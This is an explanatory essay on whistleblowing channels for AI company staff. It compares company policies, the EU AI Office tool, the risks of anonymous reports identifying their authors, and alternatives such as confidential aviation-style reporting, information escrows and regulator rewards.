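In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing increasingly dangerous models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go through an outside firm's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's own behavior. The exception is useful, but the officer is responsible for applying the rules, so many reports could question decisions he took part in.

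As of late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies, but an unpublished policy is not necessarily a bad one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored five companies in November 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published its own. Google averaged 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google had the highest average despite scoring only 2 for making its policy accessible.

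None of these companies publishes regular figures on how its channel performs, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, although Anthropic has informally shared some information on usage with METR. By comparison, 54% of the 70 companies in a Dutch study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Useful figures would include how many reports led to a change and how many people who reported had left a year later. The number of reports alone would reveal little, as with the number of errors recorded by Edmondson's hospital units.

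### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, launched a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

The employer doesn't run this channel, so it cannot close the case. But the EU's whistleblower protections did not cover breaches of the AI Act until August 2026, so people who used the channel in its first eight months had to rely mainly on secrecy. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel to report on a model sold in Europe, but European employment protections would probably not help her if her employer found out.

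### How a report can identify its author

Suppose one of a company's 600 engineers reports anonymously that a model failed a chemical weapons test on March 3 and that the release document left out the result. Only twelve people knew about the failure. The report also uses an unusual abbreviation from the evaluation team's notes, and only three of the twelve belong to that team.

| What a manager considers | Possible authors | Chance that a random guess is right |
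|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the fact that an engineer wrote it | 600 | 0.2% |
| Who knew about the failed test | 12 | 8% |
| Who also uses the abbreviation | 3 | 33% |

The manager can do better than guess at random. If one of the three argued about the test in a meeting, he might think she is four times as likely to have written the report as either of the others. He would then put the probability that she wrote it at four in six, or 67%. He may be wrong, and someone who didn't write it could suffer for it.

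OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify people who use its Integrity Line anonymously. This protection is valuable, but the manager in this example needed no metadata to identify the reporter.

The engineer could ask a lawyer to rewrite the report, which would remove the abbreviation and leave twelve possible authors. She could omit the date and the name of the test, but OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be unable to investigate a vague report. She could also wait until more people know, but the company may have released the model by then.

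Restricted access makes anonymous reporters even easier to identify. AI companies have good security reasons to let few people see their most sensitive work, but then few people could have written a report about it, and access records may show who opened the relevant files. LawAI adds that a company makes its staff easier to identify if it lets only covered employees use the channel. Opening it to everyone, as OpenAI's policy appears to do, makes reports from the safety team harder to trace.

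AI can also speed up the search for an anonymous source. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to find who had leaked information to the press. The tool reportedly compared news articles with internal messages, emails and documents to identify who had access to the information. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used such a tool on reports to its Integrity Line. Its staff would have more reason to trust the line if the company banned this in writing and let an outsider inspect records of its searches.

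### Why refusing a task is rarely anonymous

An engineer cannot refuse anonymously to approve a test, because the manager who asked her will know she declined. Anonymous reporting only lets her complain about the test under a case number instead of her name.

Reporting anonymously and then refusing can also expose her. If an anonymous complaint about the test arrives on Monday and she refuses to approve the test on Wednesday, her manager will probably connect them. She is safer if she reports the problem and asks for an independent review before anyone assigns her the task, so that the objection comes from the reviewer. That requires her to see the problem early, and it fails if her manager still asks for her signature after the review.

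### What past cases show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases randomly selected from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. At least 17 of the 30 (57%) suffered retaliation, and as many as 20 (67%) did if the unclear cases are included.

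These figures do not describe ordinary whistleblowers, because people become famous more easily when the public knows their names. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing, half of them anonymously. If 4% of the named cases and 0.6% of the anonymous ones become famous, a list of famous cases will contain 20 named people and three anonymous ones. Anonymous cases will then make up 13% of the list but half of all reports. Beri and Baker also suspect that distress kept some people from thinking about anonymity.

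The retaliation figure is probably too high for the same reason. Dismissals make news, but such a list seldom includes an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the fault. The fact that two of four people were exposed is even weaker evidence about company channels, because Manning and Winner leaked government secrets to outside publishers.

Half of the 30 first reported inside their organizations, but at least 83% eventually went outside. This fits the complaint that internal channels fail, although people whose internal reports succeeded had less reason to go outside and become famous.

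Records from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for tips about financial wrongdoing, suggest that people who report internally first are more likely to suffer retaliation. AIWI cites figures that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95% of whistleblowers who suffered retaliation. These figures come from different groups, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. The true ratio could be quite different, though it makes sense that telling an employer is riskier than telling a regulator in confidence.

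AIWI has also documented 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed in every case. Three of the six founded organizations, while Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed.

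The 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. That may be true, but the counts of anonymous and named cases are hard to compare, because AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70 and the named ones span many years. Because every anonymous case went through the press, the collection also can't show how often companies quietly solved problems through their own channels.

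The best evidence for internal channels comes from outside the AI industry. Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to AIWI's account of the study. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Counting fines and lawsuits would also miss a release that was dangerous but legal.

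### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation uses confidential reporting rather than anonymous reporting. Since 1976 the US space agency, NASA, has collected reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the aviation regulator. People give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details, send back the part of the form with the person's name on it, and share the lessons.

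The regulator cannot use these reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other recent violation. Pilots therefore gain from reporting, whereas an engineer who reports her employer usually takes a risk for no personal benefit.

An AI version could copy the independent recipient and the reward for honesty, but it would have more trouble removing identifying details. Thousands of similar flights take place every day, but only a few companies train the largest models, so a description of an unusual failure could reveal the company and even the team. Engineers who accidentally gave an agent too much access could report the mistake much as pilots do. The system would be less useful to an engineer who thinks a release is too dangerous, because she is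 disputing her employer's judgment, and sharing lessons with the industry afterwards would not stop the release.

### Complaints that wait for a match

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed another solution in *Information Escrows* (2012). Someone deposits a complaint with a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed until a chosen number of other people complain about the same thing. The cautious engineers in Granovetter's threshold model hold back because they don't want to go first, and with an escrow nobody has to. Matching complaints are also more convincing, because each person wrote theirs before learning of the others.

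Suppose ten engineers know that a test is inadequate, each has a 30% chance of placing a complaint in escrow, and the third party holding the complaints releases them once there are three. The chance of a release is about 62%. If only three engineers know about the test, all three must complain, and the chance falls to about 3%. Requiring only two complaints would raise it to about 22%, but managers could then easily guess who had complained. An escrow therefore works worst for information that few people have, which is also the hardest to report anonymously.

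Waiting for others to complain is dangerous if the release is next week, so people should be able to set a date on which their complaint goes forward even if it is the only one. The third party also has to check privately who is depositing complaints. Otherwise a manager could submit a few false ones to find out whether anyone else had complained.

### Advisers, directors and money

An outside ombudsperson could hear concerns in confidence, as military ombudspersons do for research subjects, and raise them without naming who brought them. They might also notice if three teams reported the same fault. But ombudspersons usually cannot order anyone to act, and a company that pays an ombudsperson can replace them if it finds them inconvenient. A fixed term that only the board could cut short would make replacing them harder.

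*A Right to Warn* calls for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board. Unlike an ombudsperson, directors can overrule the chief executive. However, they meet only occasionally and rely on executives to explain technical matters, so they would need their own expert to judge a complaint about a safety test.

Legal-aid funds reduce the loss from being punished but leave the chance of punishment unchanged. The engineer in the earlier invented example expected to lose twice as much by refusing as by complying, so a fund would have to cover more than half of her loss from refusing before refusal became worthwhile. AIWI offers grants for legal defense, and its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The service could help an engineer find out whether her concern is reasonable before she risks anything.

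Regulators can also pay people to report. The SEC gives successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and Beri and Baker recommend a similar or larger share for AI. Money was a motive in only 27% of their cases, but just four of the 30 people had used a legal process that could have paid them. A share of the fine would achieve little under California's present law, SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million, so the SEC's percentages would yield at most $100,000 to $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. There would also be no fine to share if a danger broke no law. New York City's council planned to consider a pilot program of financial incentives for AI whistleblowers at a hearing in October, according to WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI*.

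### False reports, leaks and complaints that go nowhere

Anonymity makes false reports safer to file, and rewards could make them profitable. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Investigators can treat an anonymous report as a reason to look for evidence rather than as evidence. Evidence is easier to find for a skipped test, which leaves records, than for a private conversation. But checking reports takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics think the 30 to 50 staff who sort them are far too few.

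Transformer reports that executives also fear staff will give away trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. An internal channel reduces this risk because the information stays in the company, and staff who trust the channel have less reason to call a journalist. But OpenAI's policy also invites staff to report colleagues who disclose confidential information or use unapproved communication channels. Staff can therefore use the same Integrity Line to report whistleblowers.

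The most serious objection is that a reporting channel can take in complaints without changing anything. The company can acknowledge a report, review it, send polite updates and still release the model on schedule. An engineer who might otherwise have gone to the attorney general in March may still be waiting for an answer in June. Most of the whistleblowers Transformer's journalist has worked with went to the press only after an official channel had failed them.

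A company could prevent this by requiring itself to respond in writing to any report of a serious fault in a model before releasing it. Anyone could then delay a release by filing a report, so the company might limit the delay to five working days. It might also let the directors end the delay sooner if they signed a statement that they had read the report and decided to go ahead.
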